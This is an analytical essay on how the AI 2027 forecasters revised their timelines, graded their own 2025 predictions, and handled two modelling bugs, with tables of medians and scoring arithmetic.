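The project published three timelines forecasts after the reply, dated 31 December 2025, 2 April 2026 and 16 August 2026 on its website. The first used a new model, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that it put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The five-year figure uses Lifland's median settings and compares the January 2027 date for a superhuman coder from the superexponential version of the old model with the new model's December 2031.

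| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for various settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |

Slower progress than expected on METR's measure explains only about 0.6 years of the change in the forecast. Most of the change came from better modelling, and part of that was error correction. The old model implicitly assumed that improvements to AI software never get harder to find, and the forecasters said they had not realised it made this assumption. Adding the computing power that experiments need was a revision rather than an error correction, because the old model had left it out.

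The forecasters' own medians moved later too. In April 2025 Lifland had deliberately set his later than the model's, to allow for faults in it. Kokotajlo had moved his from 2027 to 2028 mainly because the project's second method convinced him. These are their medians for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
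| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported the January figures as a retreat from 2027. AI Futures Project objected that the newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The project admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently, so it is partly responsible for the confusion.

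In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the "automated coder", a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's new task set showed faster growth in time horizons, and the latest models had kept up the pace. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time of four months, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

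Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because if a forecaster's revisions are predictable, he was not using all the available information earlier. Kokotajlo's December forecast had this flaw. He wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected his next update to go that way, yet he left his median unchanged. He should have moved it immediately by the amount he expected to move it later.

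### How the authors graded their own predictions

On 12 February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, if something was predicted to take six months and took nine, the pace would be 67%.

The result depends on how one averages. Averages over categories of prediction range from 58% to 66%, while the mean over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The gap arises because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to give an overall mean of 75%:

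(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 1.00) / 8 ≈ 0.53

The forecasters preferred to average by category because computing power is a weaker guide to what AI can do. That is a good reason, and the choice lowered their own scenario's score. It also affects the forecast's dates. AI 2027 puts its superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the wait is 35 months, until about March 2028, but at 84% it is 27 months, until about July 2027. Because the forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they predicted that the rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

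The wrongly drawn graph causes a second ambiguity. METR's measured time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The same results can therefore look a third slower than forecast or slightly faster. A strict scorer would use 0.66, because readers saw that curve in April 2025. The forecasters can reply that they had published the model too, and that a plotting error isn't a forecast. But they selected the typical run only after much of the outcome was known, so the assessor should report both figures.

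Graders also disagreed about a simple test score. AI 2027 predicted that AI would rise from 72% to 85% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. AI Futures Project counted a best score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside grader, lists 80% for the same model and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out about a month late, on 29 September, and calls the forecast remarkably close. AI had made 19% of the predicted gain if the best score was 74.5%, and 77% if it was 82%. AI 2027 should have specified the testing conditions, since the two graders evidently accepted different ones.

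A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's grading raised a different problem with this benchmark. OpenAI had since warned that some models had seen the benchmark's solutions in training. METR also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 minutes when human maintainers judged the work. By that measure, even the project's stricter score could overstate how useful AI was to programmers.

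The authors judged most of the story's descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including that coding agents would begin to transform programming. They acknowledged that some, such as the account of how companies train their models, were already true when they published the story. AI 2027 has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, which they recorded as a miss because they estimated the real leader's advantage at no more than two months.

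### The second grading

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in AI 2027. An assessor can't conclude from this that progress had caught up with the scenario, because the list of predictions had changed. The group removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing-power predictions for late 2025. It also left out a prediction about Chinese computing power for lack of data, and split one estimate of how much AI speeds up research into two, for public and internal models.

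Removing predictions can change the average pace considerably. Suppose five categories have paces of 20%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, which average 66%. Dropping the slowest raises the average to 77.5%, although actual progress is unchanged. The removed benchmark predictions included the one for SWE-bench, which was among the slowest by the project's own count. Removing computing-power predictions could lower the average, because those were mostly on schedule.

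Old predictions are a poor guide to how fast AI is progressing now, which is a reason to drop them from a forecast. But a score for the forecasters should include every prediction, even those whose dates have passed. The August post doesn't give results for both dates using the same set of predictions, and the two headline ranges are not enough to calculate them. An assessor can take the individual values from the project's spreadsheets, keep only the predictions that appear at both dates, average them the same way each time, and report the change in that average separately from the effect of removing predictions.

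Revising a starting estimate can also distort the measured pace. After publication, AI Futures Project decided that AI had been speeding up research less in early 2025 than it first thought. Suppose it had originally estimated a 10% speedup, later lowered that to 3%, and now believes the speedup has reached 10%. The speedup has more than tripled, but measured from the original estimate, there has been no progress. AI Futures Project acknowledges that this partly explains the very low pace on that measure.

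The AI 2027 forecasters said their biggest error was their prediction about public concern over AI. The survey they had chosen showed no movement toward the prediction, but they felt that people were paying much more attention to AI and wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. An assessor should keep the survey, since the forecasters might not have questioned it if it had moved in their favour. They also conceded that the scenario seemed to be wrong about mid-2026, when it has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects.

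### Forecasts that assume the fastest possible progress

The August update relied less on time horizons and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Starting from 1.04, which he regards as roughly the lowest plausible value after METR's second productivity trial, would give spring 2030. Starting from 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would give September 2027.

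Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the settings for all three. AI Futures Project says in a footnote that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw some results before choosing his uplift settings.

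The same post changed what the forecasts mean. From August, they apply only if nothing, such as government action, keeps AI from progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The post admitted that this had been unclear. The forecast documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

Stating the condition is better than leaving readers to guess, but it makes the forecast harder to score. If an automated coder arrives before the forecast date, the forecast was clearly too late. If it arrives afterwards, the forecasters can say that regulation or a company's caution slowed progress, and a scorer would have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. It is therefore much easier to show that the forecast was too late than that it was too early. The change also makes it harder to compare the new forecasts with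 the April ones, since a forecaster who used to allow for slowdowns would give an earlier date under the new definition without having learned anything about AI.

AI 2027 could fix this by publishing an unconditional date beside the conditional one. It could also list in advance which events would count as a slowdown and how many months of delay each would account for.

### The record sheet

The two bugs fit the record sheet as follows:

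| Field | Speedup bug | Graph bug |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and date | Median of August 2027 for a superhuman coder; April 2025 | Predicted time horizons in the shared graph; April 2025 |
| What would show it wrong | Running the model backwards | Redrawing the curve from its caption |
| Type | Programming error | Programming error; the curve also did not come from the model |
| Severity | Substantive | Substantive |
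| Who found it | titotal found the symptom in June 2025; the authors traced the cause | titotal questioned the graph in June 2025; the authors later found the bug |
| Latency | About eight months from publication, six from the critique | The same, though the authors conceded within the month that the graph was unrepresentative |
| Visibility | Public reply and corrected code | Revised graph on the AI 2027 website, marked as edited |
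| Dependent claims | New model in December 2025 | Earlier posts comparing new AI models with the curve |

Two graders might well disagree about how severe the errors are. The speedup bug accounts for nine months, but all the corrections together moved the median by 27 months and nearly halved the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The errors are substantive if the claim being assessed is that 2027 was plausible, since a 30% chance still supports it, but they are close to central if the claim is that the model made 2027 the most likely outcome.

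On a favourable reading, the AI 2027 team met nearly every standard in this kind of assessment. They published the code in which others found errors, paid two critics, and printed a partner's dissent beside their own forecasts. They changed their numbers when the model changed and listed their old medians year by year. In the February grading, they chose the less flattering average. Some of their predictions were also good. They expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $20 billion.

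All four errors favoured an early date, which supports the unfavourable reading. The speedup bug and the missing diminishing returns both made a superhuman coder arrive too early. The graph rose too fast and showed one AI model with a time horizon of 30 minutes when the correct figure was 15. If errors were equally likely to favour early and late dates, this would happen only one time in 16. The pattern suggests that the AI 2027 team checked the model less carefully because its answer matched their story. They did not run it backwards before publishing, which would have exposed the speedup bug. The pattern is only suggestive, though, because titotal was looking for reasons to doubt the early date and may have missed errors that favoured a late one.

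Many readers of the story will never have seen the corrections, and the authors still grade their own predictions from a list they can change. Nobody has shown that paying critics or conceding points predicts accuracy. Scored forecasts are the best-supported marker, but AI 2027's record on them covers less than two years.

The favourable reading is more convincing about the forecasters' conduct, but the unfavourable reading is more convincing about the model they published in April 2025. The model's median of August 2027 deserved little weight, and Lifland seems to have sensed this, since he set his own median at a date years after that. The story's timing cannot yet be judged because its superhuman coder is not due until March 2027.

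Several of AI 2027's other predictions come due on 31 December 2026. According to AI Futures Project, AI 2027 predicts that the leading AI company will reach $55 billion in yearly revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026, and that AI will make AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. In a run of the April model that matches the story, AI can also complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a person about three working weeks. That prediction may be impossible to score, because three working weeks is 120 hours and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. An outsider could grade the others in January 2027 from an archived copy of the April 2025 text, before AI Futures Project publishes its own grades.
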